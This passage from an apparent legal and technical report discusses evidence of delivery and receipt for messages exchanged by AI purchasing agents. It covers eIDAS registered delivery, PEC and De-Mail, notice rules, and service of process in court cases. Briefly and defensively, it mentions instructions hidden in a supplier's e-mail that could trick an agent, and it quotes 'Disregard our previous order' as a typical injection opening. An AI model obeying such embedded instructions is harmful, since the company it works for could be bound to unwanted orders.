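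If each message has a probability p of being the last, Birch's chance of cheating successfully is at most p, and an average run takes 1/p messages. Reducing the risk to 1% therefore takes an average of 100 messages, or one second if each message and its reply take a hundredth of a second. Reducing it to one in a million takes an average of a million messages, or nearly three hours at the same speed.

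Alder also has to keep the number of messages secret. According to a comment in the PRISM code, a recipient who knew it could win with certainty. Another version of the PRISM model gives the cheating recipient a decoder that works only some of the time. The deadline must therefore be too short for Birch to test whether a message completes the order. That is hard to ensure if Alder does not know how fast Birch's computers are. A 1% risk may be tolerable for a routine order of spare parts, but a company sending notice to end a supply contract would do better to pay for a third party.

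### What a receipt from an AI agent attests

If the two agents had exchanged the valve order under the 1996 protocol, Birch's receipt would prove that a system with access to Birch's key signed for the encrypted text. It could not prove that Birch's agent understood or agreed to the order, because Birch signs before the order is readable. Under the draft ISO guideline discussed earlier, it counts as proof of receipt but not proof of knowledge.

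An automated system can sign for an order without processing all of it. A gateway at the edge of Birch's network might sign the receipt before a faulty queue loses the order, or the software might cut a long attachment to fit the AI model's input limit. A more useful record would include a second signed message, sent after processing, that contains the order's hash and repeats the quantity, price and total. Birch's acceptance could serve as this message. If it read "10,000 valves, €40,000", it would show that Birch's system had processed those figures, and Alder's software could compare the total with the €5,000 limit before Birch shipped anything.

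Ordinary software should run the protocol, because the steps require no judgement and a malicious message might trick an AI model into signing a false receipt. It should also handle retries. As Pagnia and colleagues explain, a party on a network with unpredictable delays cannot tell whether the other side is slow or has stopped. If Alder's agent gave up waiting and sent the order again under a new label, Birch could end up with valid proof of two orders, for 20,000 valves in all. A retry should therefore reuse the original label.

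Nobody had yet deployed non-repudiation protocols of this kind when Bella and Paulson wrote, around 2001. Today's agent messaging protocols, such as Agent2Agent, may not offer signed receipts, so a company should check the current specification before relying on one. A usable receipt needs the recipient's signature over the message's hash and identifier, in a form that the sender can store and a court can verify later. A reply of "received" over an encrypted web connection is not enough. The connection lets Alder's system verify that it is talking to Birch's server, but both ends hold the keys that protect the traffic, so Alder could have fabricated its record of the reply.

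## Registered electronic delivery in European law and practice

Under the exchange protocols, Birch's software must sign a receipt. In registered electronic delivery, a regulated company carries the order and produces the evidence, so Alder depends much less on Birch's cooperation. The company is the trusted third party that fair exchange requires, but it handles every message from start to finish.

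The European Union's eIDAS Regulation defines an electronic registered delivery service as one that transmits data between third parties electronically, provides evidence of how it handled the data, including proof of sending and receipt, and protects the data against loss, theft, damage and unauthorised changes. According to ENISA's *Security guidelines on the appropriate use of qualified electronic registered delivery services* (2016), the data can be of any type and travel by any electronic means, not only e-mail. A purchase order made up of data fields can therefore be sent through such a service, just as a letter can.

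### The route of the order

ETSI, a European standards organisation, publishes the main technical standards. EN 319 521 contains policy and security requirements for providers. EN 319 522 covers the architecture, the evidence and the formats that let providers pass messages to each other. ETSI's *Electronic Signatures and Infrastructures (ESI); Electronic Registered Delivery Services* (2023), a draft of the first part of EN 319 522, describes how a message travels. If Alder and Birch used different qualified providers, the valve order would take this route:

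1. Alder's provider has verified the company's identity in advance. When the purchasing agent connects, the provider authenticates it as Alder, for example by a certificate installed on Alder's server.
2. The agent submits the order together with Birch's identifier. The provider accepts it and issues a record called SubmissionAcceptance.
3. The provider secures the order with its own seal and adds a qualified time stamp, which fixes the time of sending.
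4. The provider looks up which provider serves Birch, checks that it is trustworthy, for instance on an official list, and relays the order. Birch's provider confirms this with a RelayAcceptance.
5. Birch's provider may tell Birch that a message is waiting and ask whether Birch will take it. Many services could leave this step out, because the standard makes it optional.
6. Birch's provider makes the order available to Birch inside the service. ETSI calls this consignment, and the record is a ContentConsignment.
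7. Birch's sales agent connects, and the provider authenticates it as Birch.
8. The order leaves the service and enters Birch's own system. ETSI calls this handover, and the record is a ContentHandover.
9. Birch's provider makes its records available to Alder's provider, which can then attest the delivery to Alder.

The standard also has records for refusals and failures. These are the main ones:

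| Record | Event | Issuer | Is the record mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubmissionAcceptance, SubmissionRejection | The sender's provider accepts or refuses the message | Sender's provider | Yes |
| RelayAcceptance, RelayRejection | The next provider takes over the message or refuses it | The next provider | Yes, if the message passes between providers |
| RelayFailure | The message cannot reach the next provider | The provider trying to relay it | Yes, if this happens |
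| ConsignmentAcceptance, ConsignmentRejection, AcceptanceRejectionExpiry | The recipient agrees to take the message, refuses it, or lets the deadline pass | The provider that asked | Recommended |
| ContentConsignment, ContentConsignmentFailure | The message becomes available to the recipient inside the service, or fails to | Normally the recipient's provider | Yes, if this happens |
| ContentHandover, ContentHandoverFailure | The message reaches the recipient's own system, or fails to | Recipient's provider | Only if there is no consignment record |
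| RelayToNonERDS | The message leaves for a system outside registered delivery | The relaying provider | Recommended |

A provider that has recorded consignment does not also have to record handover. Alder's evidence may therefore show only that the order was available in Birch's mailbox. Suppose it became available at 10:00, but Birch's agent was offline and collected it at 14:00. ETSI lets each service's policy define which event counts as successful delivery, so one provider might report delivery at 10:00 and another at 14:00. Alder should find out which event its provider uses before an agent relies on a report that an order was "delivered".

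Unlike the German carrier's premature signature, each record is supposed to attest to an event that has already happened, but it does so only if the software creates it at the right moment.

### What Articles 43 and 44 provide

Article 43 of the European Union's Regulation provides two levels of protection. Under the first paragraph, a court may not deny legal effect or admissibility to data sent and received through a registered delivery service solely because the data are electronic or the service is not qualified. Ordinary signatures have the same minimum protection, so Alder would still have to persuade the court that an ordinary provider's records are reliable.

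The second paragraph applies only to qualified services and creates four presumptions:

- The data are intact.
- The identified sender sent them.
- The identified addressee received them.
- The date and time of sending and receipt that the service indicates are accurate.

Article 44, *Requirements for qualified electronic registered delivery services*, lays down six conditions for these benefits:

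- One or more qualified trust service providers must run the service.
- The service must identify the sender with a high level of confidence.
- It must identify the addressee before delivering the data.
- A qualified provider's advanced signature or seal must secure the sending and receipt, so that nobody can change the data undetectably.
- If sending or receiving requires a change to the data, the service must clearly indicate the change to both parties.
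- A qualified time stamp must show the date and time of sending, of receipt and of any such change.

When several qualified providers handle a message, all of them must meet these conditions.

"A high level of confidence" is vague, and for years providers and auditors had no official list of standards that would satisfy it. The European Commission adopted one in September 2025, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1944* (2025). A provider that follows an adapted version of EN 319 521 is presumed to comply with Article 44, but it may prove compliance in other ways. The adaptations include penetration tests at least yearly, vulnerability scans at least quarterly, and certified hardware for the provider's signing key. Providers must also create evidence about the events in EN 319 522 and make it available to interested parties with a legitimate claim to it.

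The Commission's rules on verifying identity are stricter for recipients than for senders. A provider must verify a recipient's identity with a "very high" level of confidence. Birch, as recipient, could prove its identity with the certificate for a qualified seal, whereas Alder, as sender, could use one for an advanced seal. A plausible reason is that a mistake about the recipient would both give a stranger the message and give the sender a presumption that the right company received it.

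The provider must archive the evidence or a hash of it. If the provider keeps only a hash, it can be used to verify a copy of the evidence that Alder presents, but not to recover one that Alder has lost. The service does not include archiving the message itself, as ENISA points out, so both companies should keep the order and its evidence in their own systems.

### Applying the presumptions to Alder's order

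Suppose Alder's order for 10,000 valves and Birch's acceptance both go through a qualified service, the order at 10:00:00 and the acceptance two seconds later. If Alder refuses to pay, a court in the EU must presume, unless Alder proves otherwise, that Alder sent the order, that the order was for 10,000 valves when Alder sent it, and that Birch received it at the time the service indicates. The same presumptions apply to Birch's acceptance, which would help Alder if valve prices rose and Birch tried to back out of the contract.

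If Alder had also put its own qualified seal on the order, the service would add only the presumptions of receipt and time. The two still work well together, because Article 44 requires the provider's seal but not Alder's, so an order that Birch exports without the delivery evidence may carry no proof of its origin. If the order carries Alder's own seal, anyone can check it later, even if the delivery provider has closed.

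The service's time stamps would also show the order of later messages. If an employee at Alder noticed the mistake at 10:05 and sent a cancellation, they would show that it was sent about five minutes after the acceptance. Contract law would determine whether a cancellation at that point had any effect.

A court need not presume that the content is true or that the sender had authority, and Alder and Birch might dispute either. If Birch's acceptance stated that it had 10,000 valves in stock, the service would prove that Birch sent the statement, but the stock might still be 200. As for authority, the service would produce the same set of records for an order of €4,000 and an order of €40,000.

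Finally, receiving a message is different from reading it. The sender cannot force the recipient to read a message, and ENISA's guidelines compare this to a registered letter that is never collected from the post office. Elsewhere, the guidelines describe the evidence more broadly, as proof of when the recipient "received or opened" a message. Of these two, Article 43's presumption covers only receipt. A provider may be able to show that Birch's system opened the order, but a court would weigh that evidence without a presumption.

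### When the provider makes a mistake

Article 13 makes trust service providers liable for damage they cause intentionally or negligently by failing to meet their obligations under the Regulation. Suppose Birch's provider wrongly records an urgent cancellation as delivered and then loses it, and Birch ships valves that nobody will pay for. Birch must prove that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, unless the provider is qualified, in which case the court presumes this and the provider must prove otherwise. The presumption helps Birch because the evidence about what went wrong is usually on the provider's servers.

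A provider can limit its liability by informing customers in advance that they should not use the service for transactions above, for example, €10,000, as long as third parties can recognise this limit. It is then not liable for damage from using the service for a €40,000 order. Companies that let agents choose a delivery service should therefore put such limits into the software that makes the choice. No provider would be liable for Alder's original mistake, because it would have delivered the order for 10,000 valves exactly as the agent wrote it, as promised.

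Supervision backs up the liability rules. Auditors must examine each qualified provider at least every 24 months, and the supervisory body can withdraw a provider's qualified status. The maximum fine that member states set for infringements by companies must be at least €5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Regulation does not apply to trust services used only within a closed system under an agreement between a defined set of participants. A private marketplace for trading agents could fall under this exception if only its members use its delivery service. The service's log might be excellent evidence, but Article 43 would create no presumption about it, and Article 13 would not govern the operator's liability. The members would have to write any equivalent rules into their contract.

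### PEC and De-Mail

Italy and Germany each built a national registered e-mail system before the eIDAS Regulation. Businesses in Italy came to use posta elettronica certificata (PEC) routinely, while Germany is about to abolish its system, De-Mail.

AgID's *Certified Electronic Mail (PEC)* explains the Italian procedure. The sender's provider issues a proof of dispatch, and the recipient's provider issues a proof of delivery or non-delivery. These receipts carry an official time stamp and include the original message with its attachments, so they also establish what was sent. A message between two PEC accounts has the same legal validity as a registered letter with acknowledgement of receipt. The presumptions in Article 43(2) depend on whether the service is qualified, so PEC's status under Italian law is not enough for them to apply.

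Germany's De-Mail had similar aims. The De-Mail Act dates from 2011, and the service launched the following year. The federal cybersecurity agency, BSI, supervised the providers, and its *Delivery of electronic registered mail* links to an explanation of how they met the eIDAS requirements for qualified services. The system therefore did not fail for lack of a legal or technical basis.

The Italian usage figures below come from AgID's *Statistiche sull’utilizzo della PEC* (2025). Most of the German figures come from the federal audit office, as reported in Kommune21's *Krachend gescheitert* (2021).

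| | PEC | De-Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to have an address | Public authorities, public service providers, companies and professionals | Public authorities |
| Users | 16.25 million mailboxes at the end of 2024 | 121 authorities with technical access in December 2017; two years later, 16 had built it into their workflows or specialist software |
| Messages | About 2.91 billion in 2024 | 6,000 in the federal administration, against an expected 6 million |
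| Costs | Users pay providers for mailboxes | At least €6.5 million in federal spending from 2011 to 2020 |
| Estimated benefit | €3.5 billion from 2008 to 2022 | €3,500, against a forecast of €3.5 million for 2016 to 2019 |

The figures measure slightly different things. AgID counts messages both sent and received, so a message between two PEC mailboxes may be counted twice. The German count excludes messages outside the federal administration. But correcting for these differences could not close the gap, even if it halved the Italian figure.

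The estimate of PEC's benefits comes from the market researcher IDC, according to LineaEDP's *La PEC compie 20 anni*. IDC expected a further €650 million in benefits in 2026 from almost 3.5 billion messages, or about 19 cents per message. A registered letter costs much more, so IDC does not seem to have assumed that every PEC message replaced one. The estimate still depends on a guess about what people would have done without PEC.

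De-Mail was forecast to save €3.5 million on 6 million messages, but the administration sent only 6,000 and saved €3,500. The saving per message was still about 58 cents, as planned, which is somewhat reassuring about the technology.

### Why one succeeded

In *De-Mail*, a May 2026 history on the German technology site heise, Borchers puts most of the blame on the delivery rule. A binding official message counted as delivered when the authority sent it to an authenticated recipient, regardless of when the recipient opened the mailbox. Providers had to announce new messages in the customer's normal e-mail account, but they did not have to record when they did so. A citizen who signed up therefore risked missing a deadline for an objection or a payment and got little in return.

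This gives citizens a good reason to stay away, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Italy has much the same rule. A PEC message counts as delivered even if the recipient never accesses the account.

The larger difference is that Italian law required companies and professionals, as well as authorities, to join, so a business with a PEC address could reach most of the organisations it dealt with. The number of mailboxes jumped around the deadlines for joining. It nearly doubled in the last months of 2009, from about 700,000 to 1.35 million, when a deadline for professionals expired. It grew by more than 40% at the end of 2011, when the deadline for existing companies fell, and by 30% around the June 2013 deadline for sole traders. Businesses that had to check the mailbox anyway then had a reason to send from it.

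Borchers recounts that German law required authorities to open a De-Mail mailbox by March 2016, but citizens could ignore the system, and nearly all did. Authorities so had few people to write to and little reason to connect De-Mail to their office software. The federal auditors also pointed to competition from the state's own online portals, which included mailboxes for official decisions. The interior ministry replied that those mailboxes were only for exchanges about an application and could not replace written form.

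Distrust added to De-Mail's problems, because providers briefly opened messages to scan them for viruses and users had no option of end-to-end encryption until 2015. By early 2021 the head of Deutsche Telekom, by far the largest provider, was calling De-Mail a dead horse, and the company then left the market. The De-Mail Act expires at the end of 31 December 2026 under the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), a law to reduce bureaucracy.

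The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of compulsion. Still, the timing of the jumps in Italy makes compulsion the best single explanation, and Italian citizens, for whom PEC is optional, are not the main source of its success. This suggests that good evidence rules will not be enough for companies like Alder and Birch if their trading partners have no reason to join the same system.

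### What AI agents would need

Software can already send registered messages. ETSI's model includes business applications that connect without a human user, and the European Commission gives two examples of automated access that don't require a person to type in a code. A company can register a certificate that identifies its machine when the machine opens an encrypted connection, or a seal certificate that its system uses to authenticate itself.

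The sender is still Alder, not the agent, because the Regulation defines a user of trust services as a natural or legal person, or a natural person who represents someone else. The evidence for the valve order would therefore identify Alder. If all of Alder's agents shared one certificate, the evidence would not show which of them placed the order. It also would not show that an outsider had tricked the agent into ordering, for example with instructions hidden in a supplier's e-mail.

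ETSI's draft offers a starting point. It covers delegation, in which a sender lets another entity act for it, and would in principle let any uniquely identified system, service or function send or receive. But its formal definitions restrict both roles to natural and legal persons. Providers would need a common way to identify agents and to check that Alder had delegated the task before they could name an agent alongside Alder in the evidence. In the meantime, Alder could register a separate certificate for each agent, if its provider allows this. It could then also cut off one faulty agent without stopping the others.

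Price matters less for orders than for conversation. Customers pay for PEC by the mailbox. In its *Aggiornamento sul rinnovo delle caselle PEC*, the Italian supplier Archibo announced an extra charge of €15 plus VAT per renewal from March 2026. If renewal is annual, that comes to about 8 cents for each of the 179 messages an average mailbox handled in 2024, on top of the basic fee. An agent sending 1,800 messages an hour would reach 179 in six minutes, and providers are unlikely to carry that traffic for the price of an ordinary mailbox.

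Charging by the message would add little to the cost of an order but could make long negotiations expensive. A government bill in the German Bundestag puts the cost of posting an ordinary letter at about €1.15. If registered electronic delivery cost the same, it would add 0.03% to the 1,000-valve order that Alder wanted. But 1,800 messages an hour would cost €2,070 an hour, and two agents haggling over price could exchange hundreds of messages for a single purchase. Companies could use ordinary channels for haggling and registered delivery for orders, acceptances and cancellations.

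For the remaining messages, Alder could send Birch one registered message an hour containing the hashes of everything their agents had exchanged. The presumptions would cover the list of hashes and the time of the hourly message, but not the time of each original message, so this method suits routine records better than messages with a deadline.

Delay is harder to judge. ENISA describes electronic transmission as virtually instantaneous, but Article 44 sets no maximum delivery time. An order sent between two providers involves a lookup, a relay, several signed records and at least two time stamps, and the acceptance then goes through the same process in the other direction. Two seconds may be too short for both the order and its acceptance. If the recipient's provider also asks for consent before consignment and waits for a human to give it, delivery could take days. Agents would need a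 service that answers such requests automatically or skips them, and software that waits for the delivery record before it treats an order as sent.

Programs can use these services, but not yet through a uniform interface. ETSI has standardised the interface through which providers relay messages to each other, but leaves each provider to design its own for submitting and collecting them. A company that changes provider may therefore have to rewrite the connection to its agents. ETSI acknowledges that a common interface would help. The two companies must also agree on a format for the order itself, because a service can deliver a file intact that Birch's agent cannot process.

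Even then, Alder's agent could send a registered order only to companies it can reach. Under the amended Regulation, qualified providers may, but need not, agree to make their services work together. If they do, they must follow the parts of EN 319 522 listed in the Commission's 2025 rules. If Birch has no registered address, or its provider has no link to Alder's, the order has to leave the system, and the best evidence Alder can get is a record that its provider passed the order to an ordinary mail server. The Commission's proposed European Business Wallets might give more companies an address, but for now Alder would have to ask each supplier to sign up.

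## Receipt and service of process: when notice counts

Delivery records can show that a message became available to Birch at 10:05, but other rules determine whether and when it takes legal effect. For business messages, reaching the recipient is usually enough, even if the message goes unread. Courts require more before they rule against someone who has not appeared, because that person could lose a case without having heard of it.

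### Four tests for one cancellation

Suppose an employee at Alder notices the order for 10,000 valves and e-mails a cancellation to Birch's order inbox, which only Birch's sales agent reads. Birch accepted the order at 10:00:02. The companies' standard terms let a buyer cancel by giving notice within 15 minutes of acceptance, but do not define when a buyer has "given notice". The e-mail leaves Alder's server at 10:05:00 and enters Birch's at 10:05:04. A fault in Birch's login system then keeps the agent out of the inbox until 10:20. The agent processes the message at 10:21, and Birch's sales manager first hears about it at 16:00.

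Under a dispatch test, the notice counts once Alder has sent it. The UN's 1980 convention on international sales of goods (CISG) applies this test to notices about a breach. If Alder used a suitable method to complain about leaking valves and the complaint got lost, Alder could still rely on it. The CISG Advisory Council (2024), a group of scholars whose opinions are influential but not binding, says an electronic message is dispatched when it leaves a system under the sender's control. The sender must also have used a format and address that the recipient has accepted, at least by implication.

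Under section 15 of UETA, the American model law, Birch receives a message when it enters a system that Birch has designated or uses for messages of that type and from which Birch can retrieve it. The message must be in a form the system can process, but no individual needs to know it has arrived. The official comments compare this to a recipient who never reads a mailed notice, and explain that the rule stops people from avoiding receipt by leaving messages on a server. They also suggest judging the recipient's ability to retrieve a message by whether the sender did anything to prevent retrieval. Alder did nothing to prevent it, so Birch's login fault should not delay receipt.

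The United Nations' *Electronic Contracts Convention* (2005) covers contracts between businesses in different countries, if the law of a participating state applies. Under Article 10, a message sent to an address that the recipient has designated counts as received when the recipient becomes able to retrieve it. The convention presumes that this happens when the message reaches the address, but Birch could try to prove that its agent had no access until 10:20. A message sent to any other address counts as received only once the recipient can retrieve it and is aware that it was sent there.

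| Test | A rule that uses it | When Alder gave notice | Before 10:15:02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch | CISG, for notices about a breach | 10:05:00 | Yes |
| Entry into a designated system | UETA, section 15 | 10:05:04 | Yes |
| Ability to retrieve | 2005 convention, designated address | 10:20, if Birch proves the fault and the court accepts it as an excuse | No |
| Awareness | 2005 convention, any other address | 10:21 or 16:00, depending on whose awareness counts | No |

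The login fault could therefore decide who bears the cost of a €40,000 order, but Birch's argument about it is not strong. The CISG Advisory Council also says a message "reaches" somebody when they are able to retrieve it, but it puts the risk of internal technical problems on the recipient, who can choose a better provider or build a better system. A court might well read the 2005 convention the same way. Companies can avoid the argument by stating in their terms when notice counts, for example when it enters a named inbox.

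Without the 15-minute clause, the cancellation would fail under all four tests. Under the CISG, a buyer can generally revoke an offer only if the revocation reaches the seller before the seller sends an acceptance, and Birch's agent took two seconds to send one. Section 130 of the German Civil Code is stricter. In the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation, a declaration to an absent person takes effect when it "reaches" them, unless a revocation reaches them earlier or at the same time, so a revocation that arrives even one second after the order is too late.

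Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this rule to e-mail in case VII ZR 895/21 (2022). A creditor's lawyer had e-mailed the other side at 9:19 and tried to withdraw the message in a second e-mail at 9:56. The court held that a business e-mail arrives when it is ready for retrieval on the recipient's mail server during normal business hours, even if nobody opens it. The second e-mail therefore came too late to withdraw the first.

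That ruling concerned business hours, which AI agents do not keep. German lawyers traditionally treat a message as arriving when the recipient could normally be expected to take notice of it. If Alder's order came in on Saturday night and its cancellation on Sunday morning, both might count as arriving when Birch opened on Monday, and the cancellation would be in time. But if Birch advertises an agent that answers at any hour, Birch can reasonably be expected to take notice on Saturday night. Running the agent around the clock would then give both Birch and its customers less time to take back a mistake.

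### The wrong inbox and the overcautious filter

All of these rules depend on the address. The CISG Advisory Council says a company does not normally agree to receive every kind of message at every address it has. For instance, a sender should not send the acceptance of an offer to an inbox that it knows, or ought to know, is only for consumer complaints. The sender also bears the risk of misspelling the address, unless the recipient's system forwards the message to the right one.

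Agents make this more important because a company may give each of them its own address and a narrow task. Birch might have one agent for orders, another for invoices and a third for technical questions. A cancellation sent to the technical agent could go unprocessed, although a human engineer would probably have passed it on. Birch can reduce the problem by publishing one address for legal notices and having every agent forward such messages to it. Alder should then use that address, because the Council says senders should respect a recipient's choice.

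The Council puts the risk of a spam filter on the recipient, who programmed it, but adds that a recipient may not have agreed to receive messages in a form that filters often catch. AI agents commonly need a further filter against malicious instructions hidden in incoming messages, and a genuine cancellation can look like such an instruction. For example, a buyer might write "Disregard our previous order", which is also a fairly typical opening for an attack. If Birch's filter deleted Alder's e-mail for that reason, Birch would bear the loss under the Council's reasoning. Birch would be wiser to send suspicious messages to a person than to delete them.

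A message can also arrive in a form the agent cannot use, such as a photograph of a signed letter sent to an agent that reads only text. UETA requires a form the recipient's system can process, so Birch might argue that it never received the letter. The argument is weaker if the mail system can display the photograph and only the agent cannot read it. A customer writing to an ordinary e-mail address cannot know what software is behind it.

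### Does Birch know what its agent has read?

Receipt does not usually depend on anyone's knowledge, so it makes little difference to receipt that only software reads the inbox. But under the 2005 convention, knowledge can determine whether a message sent to the wrong address counts. It can also affect damages, because a seller usually cannot recover losses that it could reasonably have avoided. Suppose Alder's cancellation came too late to end the contract, and Birch shipped the valves at 14:00. A court might refuse to make Alder pay for the shipping if Birch "knew" at 10:21 that Alder did not want the valves, but Birch would not be at fault for the expense if it learned only at 16:00.

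Few court decisions address this point. The *2005 Electronic Contracts Convention* defines automated message systems and protects contracts made through them, but does not state whether processing by such a system makes the addressee "aware". The CISG Advisory Council comes closest to an answer, saying that AI systems used to conclude contracts should be treated like other electronic communications controlled by and attributable to human operators. But it expressly leaves open when a company is taken to know information received by someone uninvolved in the matter.

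The law often attributes an employee's knowledge to the company if it concerns that employee's job. There is a good case for applying the same rule to messages handled by software. Birch saves a clerk's wages by assigning its inbox to software, and it should not also gain the advantage of never knowing what its customers write. Otherwise a company could avoid unwelcome knowledge by removing people from its correspondence.

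"Processed" can describe very different events. An agent may have extracted the order number and marked the order as cancelled, read only the first page of a long message, or filed the text for later without acting on it. A clerk who opened the message could testify about what she understood, but for software the best evidence is probably a record made at the time. If Birch's log for 10:21 contains "cancellation, 10,000 valves", a court could reasonably find that Birch knew of the cancellation. A log showing only that the agent opened the message is much weaker evidence.

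Under UETA, an electronic acknowledgement establishes that Birch received a message, but not by itself that the text received matches the text sent. As with the original order, a reply that repeats the contents would be better proof of what Birch received. Whether that reply also binds Birch to accept the cancellation depends on whether it can be attributed to Birch.

### Why lawsuits need better notice

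Service of process is the formal delivery of court documents to notify a defendant of a claim. If the defendant does not respond, the court can enter a default judgment, which may be enforceable in full without a trial. Birch can therefore lose the chance to defend itself by missing a summons, which is more serious than the one shipment it might lose by missing a cancellation.

The main American authority is *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.*, a 1950 Supreme Court case (FindLaw, 2024). A New York bank had pooled 113 small trusts, together worth nearly $3 million, into one fund. It asked a court to approve its accounts, which would end the beneficiaries' right to sue it for mismanagement during the period the accounts covered. As state law required, the bank announced the proceedings in a local newspaper for four weeks. The notice named the trusts but not the beneficiaries, although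 the bank had many of their addresses and regularly sent them money.

The Supreme Court held that notice must be "reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances", to inform interested parties and let them object. The sender should use a method that someone who really wanted to reach the absent person might choose, because "process which is a mere gesture is not due process". The bank therefore had to send at least an ordinary letter to beneficiaries whose addresses it knew. Newspaper notice was enough for those it could not identify or find with reasonable effort, even though they would probably never see it.

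The test applies to the method at the time the plaintiff chooses it. Like the commercial rules, it does not require proof that the defendant read the papers. But a plaintiff cannot use an address that merely works if a better one is available. For example, Birch could not send a summons only to Alder's purchasing agent when it knows the address of Alder's head office.

### Service by e-mail

Under Rule 4(f) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a plaintiff can serve a defendant outside the United States through a treaty procedure or, in some cases, by methods such as personal delivery or mail with a signed receipt. Rule 4(f)(3) also permits any other means that a court orders, unless an international agreement prohibits it.

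The leading case on service by e-mail is the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Rio Properties, Inc. v. Rio Intern. Interlink* (2002). The owner of the Rio casino in Las Vegas sued a Costa Rican gambling website for using its name. The website's Miami address belonged to a courier company that had no authority to accept court papers but passed them on anyway. A lawyer in Los Angeles telephoned the casino, said that his client's copy was partly illegible, and asked for a better one. He declined to accept service but asked the casino to tell him when it had served his client.

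An investigator found no address for the gambling company in Costa Rica but learned that it preferred e-mail. The trial court ordered service by e-mail and by post to the lawyer and the courier. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit approved, rejecting the argument that a plaintiff must first try all the other methods in Rule 4(f). It reasoned that a company that had made itself reachable only by e-mail could hardly complain about receiving an e-mail. The company then took part in the case but lost by default because it obstructed the exchange of evidence.

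The US District Court for the District of Connecticut has pointed out that *Rio* does not mean courts should always permit service by e-mail, because a judge must weigh e-mail's limitations against its benefits in each case. One limitation, according to the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2012), is that there is often no way to confirm that a message and all its attachments arrived. The delivery services described earlier would remove much of that doubt. American courts also disagree about whether the main treaty on service abroad rules out e-mail in countries that object to service by post.

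### The European rule: consent first

Regulation (EU) 2020/1784 governs the service of court documents between EU member states. Under Article 18, a court can send documents by registered letter with acknowledgement of receipt. Article 19 also permits direct electronic service on somebody with a known address for service in another member state, if the law of the court's own country allows that method in domestic cases. There are two ways to do it:

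- The sender uses a qualified registered delivery service, and the addressee has expressly agreed beforehand to electronic service in legal proceedings.
- The sender uses ordinary e-mail, and the addressee has expressly agreed beforehand to e-mail at a specified address in those particular proceedings. The addressee must also confirm receipt, including the date.

The second route has an extra safeguard because ordinary e-mail lacks the delivery presumptions that come with a qualified service. Both routes require express consent, so Alder would not agree to electronic service of court papers merely by connecting its purchasing agent to registered delivery. This protects companies that have an automated inbox for orders and have never considered that court papers could be served there.

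The gambling company in *Rio* could have blocked service under Article 19 by withholding its consent, and a court could not have used the article to serve a defendant without a known address. European courts would need another method for such defendants, often one in national law. German law also provides for private notices. Section 132 of the Civil Code lets a sender serve a declaration through a court bailiff, or by public notice if the recipient's whereabouts are unknown.

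Courts and authorities in different member states have had to use a decentralised IT system to exchange documents since 1 May 2025, according to the European e-Justice Portal's *Online forms concerning Regulation No. 2020/1784*. The system need not be a qualified registered delivery service, according to a recital in the text on EUR-Lex, so its records do not automatically carry the same presumptions. A draft recital on EU Monitor announced amendments to improve direct electronic service. The law that followed in 2023 added a route through the e-Justice Portal, again only with the addressee's consent.

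### Sending a summons to a wallet

Cryptocurrency thieves leave no name or address, but anyone can see the digital wallet they moved the money to. In June 2022, courts in New York and London allowed plaintiffs to send notice to such wallets.

In the New York case, *LCX AG v. John Does*, hackers took nearly $8 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange's lawyers put a specially made token with a link to the court papers into a wallet that held about $1.3 million of the proceeds. The linked page recorded when somebody clicked. In the English case, *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown*, the High Court let a man who had lost money on a fake trading site serve the people behind it by e-mail and by a non-fungible token, which is a unique entry on a blockchain. English procedure allows such alternatives if there is a good reason.

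Anyone can check on a blockchain that the token reached the wallet and when, which is excellent proof of delivery but much weaker assurance that a person will read the papers. Criminals often send unsolicited tokens whose links help them steal from wallets, so a careful owner will not click. If software manages the wallet, perhaps nobody will see the token. Service by token is still defensible under *Mullane* when the plaintiff has no better method, and the thief has a strong reason to watch the wallet.

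### A lawsuit delivered by chat: CFTC v. Ooki DAO

A 2022 case came closer to the problem of a defendant reachable only through software. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, sued Ooki DAO, an online trading operation with no office and no named managers. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that makes decisions through programs on a blockchain. Holders of Ooki's tokens could vote on changes to its trading software and on the use of its treasury.

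A company called bZeroX had run the software from 2019, with keys that let it change the code, suspend trading and move funds. In August 2021, its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, transferred the keys to the DAO. According to the CFTC, they believed this would put the business out of regulators' reach. The agency alleged that both the company and the DAO had offered leveraged trading without registering or checking customers' identities. It settled with the founders and filed its complaint against the DAO on 22 September 2022.

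The CFTC could not find anyone with authority to accept the papers, so it sent them through the help chat on Ooki's website. It also posted a notice in the online forum where token holders discussed the DAO's affairs. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that opposed using the chat, described it as a pop-up box behind an icon in the corner of the page. The US District Court for the Northern District of California approved both the chat and the forum notice in its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Alternative Service*.

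Ooki DAO did not respond in court, but four outside groups did: the DeFi Education Fund, a community of lawyers and developers called LeXpunK, and the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. The judge, William Orrick, treated their briefs as requests to reconsider. They made these main objections:

- Ooki DAO was a technology, so suing it was like trying to hold "the internet" liable.
- It was not an unincorporated association, the kind of informal group that California law allows people to sue, because its token holders had no mutual consent or common lawful purpose.
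- Messages in a chat box and a forum were not reasonably likely to reach the token holders who voted.
- The CFTC should have identified and served individual members, and it knew at least the founders.
- The CFTC had designed the case to end in a default judgment, so nobody would ever argue these points at a trial.

The fourth objection had some success. At a hearing on 7 December, the CFTC mentioned for the first time that Bean and Kistner held tokens. The US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in its *Order to Serve Individuals or Show Cause* (2022) that the DAO clearly seemed to know about the case already. But it told the CFTC to serve the two founders as well, to give the best practicable notice, and the CFTC did so.

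The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022) rejected the other objections on 20 December. The CFTC was suing the people who governed the software, not the software itself. They had joined by holding tokens, which they could have sold, and they shared the purpose of governing the DAO. Running a trading platform was not inherently unlawful, so earlier cases about street gangs did not apply. Fairness also favoured treating the group as an entity because, if the allegations were true, "someone must be responsible".

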